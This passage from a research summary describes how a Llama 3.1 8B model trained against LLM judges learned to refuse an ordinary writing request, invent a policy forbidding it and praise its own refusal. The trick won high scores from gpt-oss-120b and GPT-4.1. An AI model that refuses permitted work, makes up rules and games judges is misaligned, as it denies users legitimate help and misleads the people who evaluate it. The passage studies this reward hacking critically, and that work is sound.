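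With the judges that didn't reason, most of the chat models eventually earned close to the maximum reward while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Giving a judge criteria that gpt-oss-120b itself had written for each prompt didn't prevent it either.

With the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, but Liu and colleagues found that the trained Llama 3.1 8B was refusing requests and then praising its own refusals. When one user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The model used this strategy consistently in more than 100 examples that the team inspected.

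The trick also worked on judges not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, the model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this pattern didn't stop the trick from working on it.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the problem. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect), yet the two led to opposite outcomes. The reasoning judges were trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have copied its blind spots too. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step, chat models trained with the reasoning judges no longer received high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But shared blind spots wouldn't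 explain why the trick also worked on GPT-4.1.

A reference would probably have helped. A made-up policy shares few key points with a real essay on good habits, so RLVRR's content score for it should be low. But the study didn't test this, and its judges never had a reference.

The result also weakens the preference evidence for RLVRR and self-judging, since both used an earlier version of Arena-Hard. Their gains are unlikely to come from the same trick, because RLVRR's reward doesn't use a judge, and Shi and colleagues made a single pass over fixed pairs of answers, whereas the refusals raised scores only after 700 to 1,000 steps of training against a judge. But a high score on such a test can't rule out tricks of this kind, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers.
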